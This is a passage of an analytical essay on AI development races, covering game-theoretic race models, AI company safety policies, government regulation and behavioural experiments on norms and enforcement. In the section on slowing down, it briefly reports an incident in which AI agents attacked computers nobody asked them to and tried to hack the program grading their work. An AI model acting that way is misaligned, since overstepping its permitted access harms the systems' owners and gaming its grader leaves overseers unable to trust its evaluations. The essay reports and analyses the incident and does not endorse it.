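When several groups race to build the same powerful machine, each can finish sooner by taking less care. They might take more care if they minded less about losing to each other, if there were fewer of them, or if they knew less about one another's progress. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) puts all three influences into one small mathematical model, so each can be varied while the others stay fixed. The model was designed for artificial intelligence, but it fits any race in which finishing first brings a large advantage.

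### The rules of the race

In the model, n teams compete. Each team has a random capability c, with every value between 0 and µ equally likely. The team then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for total safety. The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Its project succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, whatever precautions the losers took.

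µ measures how much skill matters compared with recklessness. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score. When µ is 10, this gain is small compared with the differences in skill. When µ is 0.1, a team with no precautions always beats a fully careful one, however skilled the careful team is.

The model represents a team's attitude to its rivals as enmity, e, which measures how much the team minds a rival's safe success. A team's own success is worth 1 to it, a disaster is worth 0, and a rival's success is worth 1 − e. A team therefore does not care who wins if e = 0, and finds a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster if e = 1. Armstrong and colleagues left out values above 1, which would describe teams that prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

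### How much care the teams take

The solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice. The equilibrium depends on what the teams know.

Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. This is less strange than it sounds, because a laboratory may know its staff and budget but not how hard the problem is. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. The extra risk costs it ε/n, because its own carelessness matters only if it wins. Gain and cost balance when

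s = µ/(en)

If µ is at least en, the teams choose full safety. With five fully hostile teams and µ = 2, each team chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60 percent.

If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses

s = x/(1 + e(n − 1))

up to a maximum of 1. Strong teams can afford to be careful, while weak ones cut corners to have any chance at all. The most capable team still wins, so the danger comes from races in which even the best team is weak.

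If everyone knows everything, only the leader's advantage over the runner-up matters. Call it ∆. To overtake a leader whose safety is s, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to just under s − ∆. It would then get about s − ∆, compared with (1 − e)s from letting the leader win. These are equal when

s = ∆/e

so a leader that took more care than this would give the runner-up a reason to overtake it. With a lead of 0.3, a leader facing full enmity chooses a safety of 0.3. At an enmity of 0.5 it chooses 0.6, and at 0.3 or less it can be completely safe.

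The table gives the chance of disaster when µ = 2, averaged over all the capabilities the teams might have. The figures follow from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | Everyone's capability known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0% | 10% | 5% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
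| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0% | 3% | 12% |

### When goodwill is enough

Teams that know nothing about capabilities become completely safe once enmity falls to µ/n, where n is the number of teams. For µ = 2, that threshold is 0.4 with five teams and 0.1 with twenty. Enmity and the number of teams enter the formula only as a product, so halving either one has the same benefit. In this case neither attitudes nor structure matters more, and the better remedy is whichever is easier to achieve.

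When all capabilities are public, reducing enmity between teams brings the risk down towards zero, though some risk remains as long as any enmity does. Goodwill achieves less when teams know only their own capability. As enmity between two such teams nears zero, the formula still gives a risk of about 8 percent for µ = 2 and 33 percent for µ = 1. These teams need an agreement as well as goodwill, because a weak team that took more care would lose to an even weaker and more careless rival, and so has good reason to keep cutting corners.

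Reducing the number of teams can lower the risk more than improving their relations. Going from five fully hostile teams to two lowers the risk in the table from 60 percent to zero, from 67 to 33, or from 67 to 42, depending on what the teams know. Halving the enmity among the five lowers it to 20, 44 or 45 percent in the same three cases. Armstrong and colleagues therefore favour encouraging groups to merge. But when enmity is low and each team knows only its own capability, five teams are safer than two, because the best of five is less likely to be weak than the best of two.

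The technology itself can also outweigh the other factors. As µ approaches zero, skill hardly matters, and any enmity leads the teams to abandon their precautions. µ is hard to change once a field has settled on a method, so Armstrong and colleagues suggest steering research early towards approaches in which carelessness brings little advantage.

### Why more information can raise the risk

Two fully hostile teams with µ = 2 are perfectly safe when neither knows its own capability or the other's. If each learns its own capability, the risk rises to 33 percent, and if they also learn each other's, it rises to 42 percent. A team that knows neither capability has an even chance of winning, so it has a lot to lose by making its own project dangerous. A team that discovers it is weak has less to lose, because it will probably not win. Two teams that discover they are almost level know that a small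 cut in safety could decide the race.

The gap in risk between public and private knowledge widens as skill becomes more important (as µ rises). If teams' capabilities are private, disaster requires all n teams to be weak, and the chance of that shrinks in proportion to 1/µⁿ. Disaster requires only that the top two teams be close if capabilities are public, and the chance of that shrinks in proportion to 1/µ. At µ = 4, two fully hostile teams face a risk of 8 percent with private capabilities and 23 percent with public ones.

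This seems to be a reason for secrecy, but Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can make trust harder to build. Openness might reduce enmity but also show two rivals how close they are in the race.

### Is enmity an attitude?

The model defines enmity as the loss from a rival's victory divided by the loss from a disaster. Hatred raises it, but so does the prospect of bankruptcy. A company whose owners would lose everything in either case has an enmity of 1, even if everyone there likes the competitor. If its leaders also counted the strangers a disaster would kill, and so judged a disaster four times as bad as losing the race, its enmity would fall to 0.25. A contract that let the loser keep three quarters of the value of winning would also lower enmity from 1 to 0.25, without changing anyone's feelings.

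The model therefore separates rivalry from the number of teams and from what they know, but it does not separate moral concern from incentives, since either could produce a low value of e. It also leaves out failures of foresight, because each team knows exactly how much risk its own shortcuts create. Real developers don't know this precisely, and an overconfident team could be more dangerous than any in the table.

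### What later models change

In the original model, the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, added luck to a race between two teams. They call a race decisive if a small lead makes victory much more likely. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because taking shortcuts improves a team's chance of winning by more.

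Luck also changes the result about information. Teams that know each other's capabilities may find that one is far ahead, in which case neither gains much by cutting corners. In one numerical example, public knowledge was more dangerous than private knowledge only when a lead of 0.1 would win more than about 65 percent of the time. Below that threshold, public knowledge was safer. Knowing nothing was never more dangerous than either public or private knowledge.

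Emery and colleagues also count the loser's precautions, since a losing team's AI system could do harm too. This raises the risk, because losers tend to be weak teams that have taken the fewest precautions, and every team is tempted to leave safety to the others. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports a related result from a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which splitting an industry into more firms shifts its resources towards speed.

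The teams in these models choose once, but the two firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* can change speed at any moment. A disaster would end the profits of both. If the danger is low, they race. If it is high enough, self-interest alone makes the leader pause until safety research or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels of danger, either racing or restraint can persist, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. The model assumes that neither firm cares about outsiders, and restraint would be easier if they did.

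Secrecy makes breaking an understanding more tempting, because a firm that can hide its progress until it releases a product can build a longer lead before its rival responds. This result is a better guide than the older one to AI development, where companies release a series of models over several years and watch each other closely. The older result still matters when two rivals believe that one final step will decide the race.

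### A warning from one of the competitors

Dario Amodei heads Anthropic, a leading AI company that makes the Claude models. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, he doubted whether humanity's "social, political, and technological systems possess the maturity to wield" the power it was about to receive. By this account, maturity is needed in governments, laws and safety methods as well as in people. He returned to people at the end, writing that survival would depend on "our character and our determination as a species".

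Most of the remedies Amodei proposed are technical or legal. He wanted companies to train models towards a stable good character, study their inner workings, monitor them in use and publish the problems they find. He wanted governments to start with transparency laws, such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and add stricter rules as the evidence of danger becomes clearer. He also supported compulsory screening of DNA orders, citing a study in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus. He had read Joy's essay when it came out and found it prescient, but he rejected relinquishment as too pessimistic.

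Attitudes and incentives conflict in Amodei's account of one safeguard. Anthropic runs filters that block help with biological weapons, and for some models they account for nearly 5 percent of the cost of answering users. The company's choice to pay for them is evidence that it cares about preventing harm, or at least about its reputation. But Amodei feared a prisoner's dilemma in which competitors save money by removing their filters, and he did not think any single company could prevent it.

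Amodei was less hopeful about goodwill between countries. He wanted democracies to deny China advanced chips for a few years and use that time to build AI more carefully. In the public version of the race model, this would increase the leader's advantage, ∆. If ∆ doubles from 0.3 to 0.6 while enmity stays at 0.5, the leader's safety can rise from 0.6 to 1. But if the chip controls also make the rivals more hostile and enmity doubles to 1, safety stays at 0.6. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, agreed with the controls but objected to Amodei's aggressively adversarial description of the situation. Anthropic, where Amodei is chief executive, has similarly argued that democracies and not authoritarian governments must lead in AI.

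### Is Anthropic part of the problem?

Quartz described the January essay as a warning from a podium built out of venture capital. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives could produce a race to the bottom, but pointed out that Amodei's own company was winning the race. The company was preparing to go public and telling investors of a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf did not think the industry should police itself, even if Amodei's concern was genuine.

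The race model supports part of this criticism. With µ = 2, an enmity of 0.5 and no knowledge of capabilities, four teams run no risk of disaster. Adding a fifth team raises the risk to 20 percent, even though it is no more hostile than the others. A new competitor's good intentions offset this effect only if they make its own enmity, or another team's, low enough.

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a careful company can change how the others behave, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When candidates choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Engineers' moral concerns thus give employers an incentive that the race model leaves out. His evidence is his own experience, and he admits that a company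 influences the others most when it leads, which also speeds up the field.

### From keeping pace to slowing down

In January, Amodei had called stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", but by September he wanted to slow it, and he gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). First, AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, so progress had become much faster since about the summer. Second, in an incident involving OpenAI and the company Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack and had tried to hack the program that graded their work. He said milder incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

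Neither reason is about anyone's attitudes. The incident in particular suggests a lack of technical knowledge, since OpenAI did not want its agents to do this. Incentives may still have affected how quickly companies gave such agents difficult tasks and how closely they monitored them.

The plan had three steps. Anthropic immediately committed to the first, which was to give outside evaluators ongoing access much like that of employees. The second was for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, though legal obstacles meant some of these would need government support. The third was to coordinate with authoritarian governments. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* records that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US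 government to back an international effort.

If these leaders meant what they said, a lack of concern was no longer the main obstacle. Each could want everyone to slow down and still fear that a rival would press ahead. Public support is also easy to express, so what a company gives up is better evidence of sincerity. In November, Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic had delayed training. In his essay, Amodei proposed legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that OpenAI also wanted to pace development.

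### What companies promise if their rivals go ahead

Developers' safety policies show how much care they are prepared to take if competitors take less. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework likewise states that the company's adoption of the safety measures may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

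In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models. In the third version, from February 2026, the company separates what it will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It argues that if only careful developers paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

These clauses point mainly to incentives as the limit. A company indifferent to safety would be unlikely to write such a policy, but all three companies expect restraint to put them at a disadvantage if their competitors do not join in. One company's pause may indeed achieve little, but every competitor can make the same argument. Armstrong and colleagues describe how teams could reach a dangerous equilibrium in small steps, each lowering its safety a little in response to the others. OpenAI's promise to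 stay safer than the worst rival would slow this decline but not stop it.

Conditional promises can also sustain cooperation in a group, as they do among Ostrom's farmers, if each member can see that the others are keeping theirs. Embedded evaluators could provide this assurance by reporting on precautions. In the race model, however, information about capability raises the risk. Evaluators with an employee's access would see both, so their effect on the risk depends partly on what they are allowed to pass on.

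Before the Paris AI summit of February 2025, more than 16 companies had committed to safety plans of some kind. Anthropic welcomed this but said governments needed to enforce the transparency of the plans.

### What governments can enforce

The European Union can now at least partly enforce rules on AI developers. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Act has allowed the European Commission to demand information about general-purpose models, evaluate them, order changes and restrict their sale. The Commission can also fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

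These powers change companies' incentives. They apply to every company that offers a model in the EU, wherever it is based, so a careful company does not fall behind a careless one by obeying. But the largest fine may look small compared with the value of winning a race for a market worth trillions. The Act also generally exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, so it is unclear how far it covers models that a company uses only internally.

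The US federal government relies on voluntary measures for AI. In March 2026 the White House proposed a policy framework that would override state AI laws and create no new regulatory bodies (AGORA, *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*, 2026). On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that lets the government examine the most advanced systems for up to a month before release, but only if the developer agrees. He had postponed an earlier signing because he worried that a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead, Newsday (2026) reported. The final text rules out interpreting the order as a licensing requirement (The Washington Times, 2026). A week later, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Dario Amodei wanted the government to be able to block dangerous systems, a power the order had excluded.

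By September the government had still not published the framework for these reviews. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged the president to release it. Outsiders cannot tell whether a confidential review is strict, so such reviews give rival companies little assurance about each other.

At the end of that month, six large technology companies signed an accord with the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that they agreed to internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of the terms as "police yourselves". The accord may make careful conduct normal, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering giving it legal force. For now, it depends on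 the signatories' goodwill and their wish to avoid stricter rules. The binding American rules are mostly state laws. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require large developers to disclose how they manage severe risks, and exempt companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue.

American reluctance to regulate reflects both attitudes and incentives. Some officials doubt that the dangers are real, and better evidence might change their minds. Others acknowledge some danger but fear China more. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that these officials could tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if they thought falling behind was unacceptable. In the race model, such a government has an enmity close to 1.

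The United States has moved both toward and away from cooperating with China on AI safety. Amodei welcomed White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Yet days after the two presidents met, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). The Toda Peace Institute argues that a coalition of democracies cannot contain a danger of this size. It wants the United Nations to start developing verification that can work between rivals who do not trust each other, drawing on decades of arms control. Such a system would depend less on each government's goodwill than a promise would, but both governments would still have to let inspectors in.

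## Experiments that separate character from rules

In a mathematical model of a race, the modeller chooses how much the competitors mind losing. Experimenters work with real people, but they can give similar people different rules, or people from different countries the same rules, and compare the results. The people in these studies shared tokens, parked cars or collected children from day care. Nothing dangerous was at stake, which made it possible to vary one thing at a time.

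### A vote on behalf of later groups

Persson and Savulescu doubted that voters would make sacrifices for people not yet born. In *Cooperating with the future*, Hauser, Rand and colleagues (2014) gave groups of five people a small version of that choice. Each group shared a pool of 100 units, and each member could take up to 20. The pool refilled for the next group if the five took no more than 50 units in total; otherwise, every later group got nothing. Each group had an 80 percent chance of being followed by another. Later players could not reward or punish earlier ones, so a selfish player would take all 20 units.

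In the first twenty pools, everyone decided alone, and 68 percent of players took no more than their fair share of 10 units. Even so, only 4 of the 18 pools that continued to a second group had refilled, usually because a minority of the group took too much. Two full pools reached the third group and none reached the fourth.

In another twenty pools, each of the five members proposed an amount, and all five received the median proposal. All twenty pools survived until their games ended.

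A simplified calculation separates the effect of the rule from the effect of the people. Suppose that cooperative players always choose 10 units and all others choose 20. If each player decides alone, the pool refills only when all five players are cooperative, but three are enough if a vote binds everyone. The table gives the chance that a group leaves a full pool behind.

| Share of cooperative players | Everyone decides alone | Vote binds three of the five | Vote binds all five |
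|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 13% | 50% |
| 68% | 15% | 35% | 81% |
| 88% | 53% | 74% | 99% |

Without a vote, increasing the share of cooperative players from 68 to 88 percent raises the chance of success from 15 to 53 percent. A binding vote raises it to 81 percent with the share still at 68 percent. Reaching 81 percent without a vote would require about 96 percent of players to be cooperative.

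The voting rule also changed how people behaved. Under it, 88 percent of players proposed a fair share or less. Hauser and colleagues explain that many people will hold back only if others do, and that the vote assured them nobody in their group would take more than they did.

But the vote worked only if a majority cared at least a little about later groups. Players gained nothing from a pool that refilled after they left, so five selfish players would have voted to empty it. A majority usually did care enough to protect the pool, even though this meant giving up half of what they could have taken. However, the beneficiaries were other players in the same experiment, not people who would be born a century later. Players were also less generous when they had to give up more. Each time the researchers lowered the safe total by 10 units, the chance that a pool survived fell by about 15 percentage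 points.

The vote worked much less well when it bound only three of the five players and left the other two free to take what they liked. In simulations based on the players' choices, 1.5 percent of pools lasted for fifteen groups under the partial vote, compared with 84 percent when the vote bound everyone. Hauser and colleagues liken the partial vote to the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty that set emission limits for only some countries.

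The main result, the benefit of voting, has held up. Camerer, Dreber Almenberg and colleagues (2018) repeated 21 social science experiments for *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science*. They reproduced only 13 of the original findings, including this one.

### Promises without a government

The experimenters applied the result of the vote themselves, so no player had to decide whether to honour it. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) had studied whether people can enforce their own agreements. Their title, *Covenants with and without a Sword*, refers to Thomas Hobbes's 1651 claim that covenants without the sword are only words.

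Small groups drew on a shared resource that became less profitable for everyone if they took too much. Some groups could talk, once or repeatedly, but could not punish anyone. Others could pay to fine each other but could not talk. Still others talked once and could then fine each other in later rounds.

Talk alone raised earnings considerably, although nobody had to keep a promise. Fines without talk achieved little, because players lost so much paying them and imposing them on each other. The most successful groups talked first, then adopted their own penalties, and earned close to the maximum possible.

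These differences between similar groups are good evidence that rules matter, and that people can sometimes make rules without a central authority. The evidence on penalties that groups set for themselves is less certain, because groups that agree to punish their own members may have been more cooperative from the start.

### Diplomats who did not have to pay

Until late 2002, diplomatic immunity let United Nations diplomats in New York ignore parking fines. In five years they ran up more than 150,000 unpaid tickets, worth over $18 million. In *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement*, Fisman and Miguel (2007) used the city's records to compare officials from 149 countries.

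Ordinary comparisons between countries cannot separate the effects of people's norms from those of law enforcement, because countries that tolerate corruption often enforce their laws weakly too. The parking study separates them most cleanly because it measures both in one setting. The diplomats had similar jobs, and 87 percent of the missions were within a mile of the UN complex. Before autumn 2002, nobody enforced the parking rules against any of them, so local enforcement could not explain differences between countries. Then the State Department let the city take away the diplomatic plates of cars with three or more unpaid tickets. Enforcement changed for all the diplomats at about the same time, while their home countries stayed the same.

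Before the change, Kuwait averaged 249 unpaid tickets per diplomat per year, Egypt 141 and Nigeria 59, while Norway, Sweden and Canada had none. Fisman and Miguel compared these figures with an index of corruption in each country. Diplomats from a country with Norway's score would be expected to commit about 80 percent fewer violations than diplomats from one with Nigeria's. A difference in norms that wide therefore changed the number of violations about fivefold, while enforcement reduced it by more than 98 percent, or more than fiftyfold. Nigeria's average fell from 59 tickets to 0.4, close to Norway's average of zero before enforcement.

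Part of the contrast comes from the size of each change. Enforcement went from almost nothing to a penalty that few drivers would risk, and a small fine might have achieved much less. Corruption at home also predicted individual missions' parking records only roughly. Kuwait had the worst record but a fairly good corruption score, while Colombia had a poor score and no unpaid tickets.

Fisman and Miguel found little sign that diplomats parked legally because they feared trouble at home. A search of 504 European news outlets turned up only 25 stories on the subject, and officials who broke the rules early did not leave New York any sooner. Fisman and Miguel concede that this evidence is not conclusive. If home governments did restrain their staff, the "norms" in the study would partly be the rules of foreign ministries.

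Norms still mattered after the city began enforcing the rules. Diplomats from more corrupt countries continued to commit more violations than others, in roughly the same proportion as before, but the totals were so low that the difference had little practical importance.

### When people punish the cooperators

Officials imposed New York's penalties, but many informal rules depend on ordinary people punishing each other, so it matters whom they punish. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran the same game with 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities.

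Groups of four played ten rounds, and in each round every player received 20 tokens to keep or put into a common project. Each token in the project paid each of the four members 0.4 tokens, so it cost its contributor 0.6 and brought the group 1.6. If everyone contributed everything, each player earned 32 tokens, compared with 20 if no one contributed. In a second version of the game, players saw what the others had contributed and could pay one token to take three away from any of them. The table gives average contributions in seven of the cities.

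| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

The option to punish raised contributions in 11 of the 16 cities and made no significant difference in the other five. Students in every city punished people who gave less than they did. In some cities, including Muscat and Athens, many also punished people who gave as much or more, which Herrmann and colleagues call antisocial punishment. This punishment removed much of the reason to contribute. Revenge seems to have been one motive, since players punished this way more after losing tokens to punishment themselves. They didn't know who had punished them, but they had good reason to suspect the generous contributors.

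A group's willingness to give was a poor guide to how well it would use punishment. When nobody could punish, students in Melbourne contributed the least of any group, half as much as students in Muscat. Once punishment was possible, the Melbourne students contributed much more than those in Muscat. A single score for maturity, like the one in the invented example of binding constraints, would hide the difference between generosity and accepting a penalty without retaliating.

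Giving every city the same punishment rule also widened the gap between the highest and lowest city averages, from 6.6 tokens without punishment to 12.3 with it. This resembles the case in which institutions and maturity multiply, so that each is worth more when the other is strong. Herrmann and colleagues found more antisocial punishment in countries with a weaker rule of law and in countries where survey respondents were more tolerant of tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging.

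The reasons for these differences are uncertain because researchers cannot randomly assign people to nationalities. The students may have differed in character, or they may have learned different lessons from their police and courts. In some cities, they may also have seen three anonymous strangers as outsiders. A sample of a few dozen students also does not represent a country.

### A fine that made parents later

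A penalty can fail even when it falls on the right people. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) counted late pick-ups at ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. After four weeks, six centres chosen at random began fining parents 10 shekels (about $2.70 at the time) for each child picked up more than ten minutes late. The other four introduced no fine.

The centres with the fine averaged 8 late pick-ups a week before it was introduced and 16 while it was in force. They dropped the fine at the start of week 17, but lateness stayed high, at about 19 a week until the study ended. At the centres that never charged a fine, the average drifted down from 10 to 8.

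Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations but could not decide between them. The first is that parents had not known what would happen if they came late too often; a manager might, for example, have refused to keep the child. The fine led them to believe that the worst penalty was 10 shekels, less than the price of an hour's babysitting. The second is that parents had thought of a teacher's staying late as a kindness they should not abuse. The fine turned it into a service, and people feel free to buy as much of a service as they like.

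Only the second explanation involves morality. If parents had merely discovered that lateness was cheap, perfectly selfish people would have behaved the same way. Penalties can work under either explanation, and Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a large enough fine would have reduced lateness.

*The Second Day-Care Center Study* (2005) found the same pattern at ten centres, this time with records for each family. The fine increased lateness most among families who had shown the least restraint before it, as they had often been late.

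*Is a Fine Still a Price?* by Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues (2020) reached a different result with a survey. Respondents said that fines would make them less likely to be late, and they returned to their earlier answers once the fine ended. The survey found very little sign that fines had weakened their social motives. People do not always act as they say they would, so this does not refute the field experiment, but it is a good reason not to expect every small fine to backfire.

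### Crowding out

The economist Samuel Bowles generalizes the moral explanation in *The Moral Economy* (2016), where he disputes Hume's maxim about knaves. He argues that a reward or penalty can weaken people's moral motives, an effect known as crowding out, whereas economists had usually assumed that it simply adds to them. People may take a penalty as a sign that whoever set it does not trust them, or that the choice is a matter of business and not of right and wrong. Over time, people who live under such rules may learn to think only in terms of payment.

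One of his examples comes from the Boston fire department. In 2001 the commissioner replaced unlimited paid sick leave with a limit of 15 days a year and cut the pay of anyone who exceeded it. The number of firefighters who called in sick over Christmas and New Year rose tenfold from the year before.

Crowding out can make a small penalty counterproductive in the prisoner's dilemma between the two laboratories. A laboratory that gives its rival's payoff a weight of 0.7 does its safety checks if the rival does too, even with no penalty for skipping them. Suppose a regulator introduces an expected penalty of 0.5. If managers come to see the penalty as the price of skipping the checks, and the weight falls to 0.4, it would take a penalty of 0.8 to keep them careful, so they will skip the checks and pay. A penalty of 2 would still work even if the weight fell to zero.

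The danger is therefore greatest when small penalties apply to people who were already behaving well. Joy's plan to make companies insure against catastrophe could create this danger if the premiums were too low, because a firm that had paid might feel entitled to take the risk.

Bowles thinks governments should keep using incentives, and that a penalty can strengthen moral motives when its purpose is clear. In 2002 Ireland put a small tax on plastic shopping bags after a campaign about litter, and bag use fell by more than 90 percent within weeks. Shoppers seem to have taken the tax as a sign that using the bags was antisocial, although it also gave them a financial reason to stop. By contrast, the Haifa centres announced their fine in a short notice that didn't mention the teachers who had to stay behind.

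### Do dishonest surroundings make people dishonest?

If rules can change motives over time, bad institutions may damage the character that better institutions would depend on. In *Intrinsic Honesty and the Prevalence of Rule Violations across Societies*, Gächter and Schulz (2016) looked for such a link among 2,568 students in 23 countries. Each student rolled a die twice inside a cup, where nobody else could see it, and reported the first roll. Students were paid one unit of money for reporting a one, two units for a two, and so on up to five, but nothing for a six.

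Nobody could catch an individual liar, but the averages show how much the students lied as a group. Honest reports would average 2.5 units, and students who lied as much as possible would average 5. Students who reported the better of the two rolls, a smaller lie that is easier to excuse, would average about 3.5.

Gächter and Schulz had ranked countries by corruption, tax evasion and political fraud in 2003. Students from countries with few violations claimed 3.17 units on average, and those from countries with many claimed 3.53, a clear but modest difference. On average, both groups lied somewhat but stopped far short of the maximum.

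The index was at least eight years older than the experiments, and the students had been too young to affect it, so their dishonesty could not have caused the violations. Either the surroundings influenced the students, or an older culture influenced both. Gächter and Schulz think that institutions and values shape each other over generations, and a correlation cannot show how much each contributes.

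In the parking study, diplomats committed more violations the longer they stayed in New York. The increase was proportionally fastest among those from countries with little corruption, and almost all of it came before the city enforced the rules. They seem to have picked up the habits of a place without enforcement, although the pattern was no longer statistically significant when Fisman and Miguel compared each diplomat only with his or her own record. The study could not establish whether enforcement later improved diplomats' norms as well as their parking.

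In the die experiment, Gächter and Schulz estimated that about 16 percent of students would have claimed the maximum whatever they rolled. This share was unrelated to a country's level of rule violations. In countries with fewer violations, a larger share of students was completely honest, including some who might otherwise have bent the rules a little. These results matter particularly for technologies that a single person could misuse, because they suggest that good institutions might leave the worst individuals much as they were. They can only suggest this, since lying for a few coins is very different from wanting to kill.

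*Why people follow rules* (Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo, 2025) separates respect for rules themselves from three other reasons to obey: incentives, the expectations of others and concern for other people. In its basic experiments, part of a series with 14,034 participants, between 55 and 70 percent of people followed an arbitrary rule even though it cost them money. The model of the two laboratories leaves out respect for rules, which may lead a scientist to follow a safety rule even if they care little about strangers.

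*Why we follow rules even when no one's watching* (2025), the University of Amsterdam's announcement of the findings, suggests that a culture of shared values may work better than deterrence alone. That is plausible for everyday conduct, but 30 to 45 percent of participants broke the rule, which is far too many if one violation could be fatal.

*Group Identity and Peer Effects in Rule-Following* (Bicchieri, Gächter and colleagues, 2025) found that people became more likely to break a rule after seeing others break it. Enforcement may therefore protect the motives of people who would have obeyed anyway, because they see fewer others get away with breaking the rule. But penalties can also weaken those motives by crowding them out, and which effect is stronger probably depends on the size and meaning of the penalty.

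### From parking tickets to catastrophes

Some of these results do not depend on how much is at stake. If any one of five players can empty the pool, goodwill among the other four is not enough to protect it. For the same reason, a treaty is not enough if it leaves out two of the five countries able to build a weapon. The finding about retaliation probably also applies at higher stakes, since a government that punishes a treaty violator risks revenge.

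The size of people's responses is much less likely to carry over. Nearly all the parking fines were $55, and the students played for modest sums. A company that expects to win a market worth trillions has a far stronger temptation to break a rule. But its managers may be more careful than a student with 20 tokens, because a disaster could kill them. No one can run an experiment to show which influence is stronger.

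Participants could also recover from mistakes. The students had ten rounds in which to learn, and New York put up with years of illegal parking before it acted. Unpaid tickets then fell by 98 percent, but diplomats still left roughly 1,700 unpaid over the next three years. That was a success for the city, but the policy would have failed if each violation had been the release of an engineered virus. Hauser's game comes closer to a catastrophe, because a group that emptied the pool ended the game for every later group. Even with a vote that bound all five players, only 84 percent of simulated pools lasted for fifteen groups. At the same rate, only about half would last for sixty.

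In these studies, someone the participants could not overrule also enforced the rules. Experimenters carried out the vote and deducted the tokens, even when groups chose their own penalties. Cheating on a contribution or a parking space was easy to see, unlike work in a hidden laboratory. New York could discipline diplomats because they wanted to drive in a city they did not control, but governments that agree to limit a weapon have no comparable authority over them.

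## Four technologies and what limited their safe use

In 1946 the United States proposed putting an international authority in charge of atomic energy. The history of nuclear weapons since then is long enough to trace changes in people's values, in rules and incentives, and in the technology, and to see which came before a gain or loss in safety. The same can be done for biological weapons, the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and passenger aircraft, which have histories of similar length. The results differ a good deal among the four technologies.

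### Nuclear weapons

The American proposal began with a report by Dean Acheson of the State Department and David Lilienthal, who ran a public electricity company. According to the reference entry *Baruch Plan*, the report called for an international Atomic Development Authority to be the sole owner of the technology. Acheson and Lilienthal did not trust inspection alone, since a country could divert material from a power plant to a bomb between visits. Baruch presented the plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946 and added punishments that no member of the Security Council could veto. Los Alamos National Laboratory describes this framework of safeguards and verification as unprecedented.

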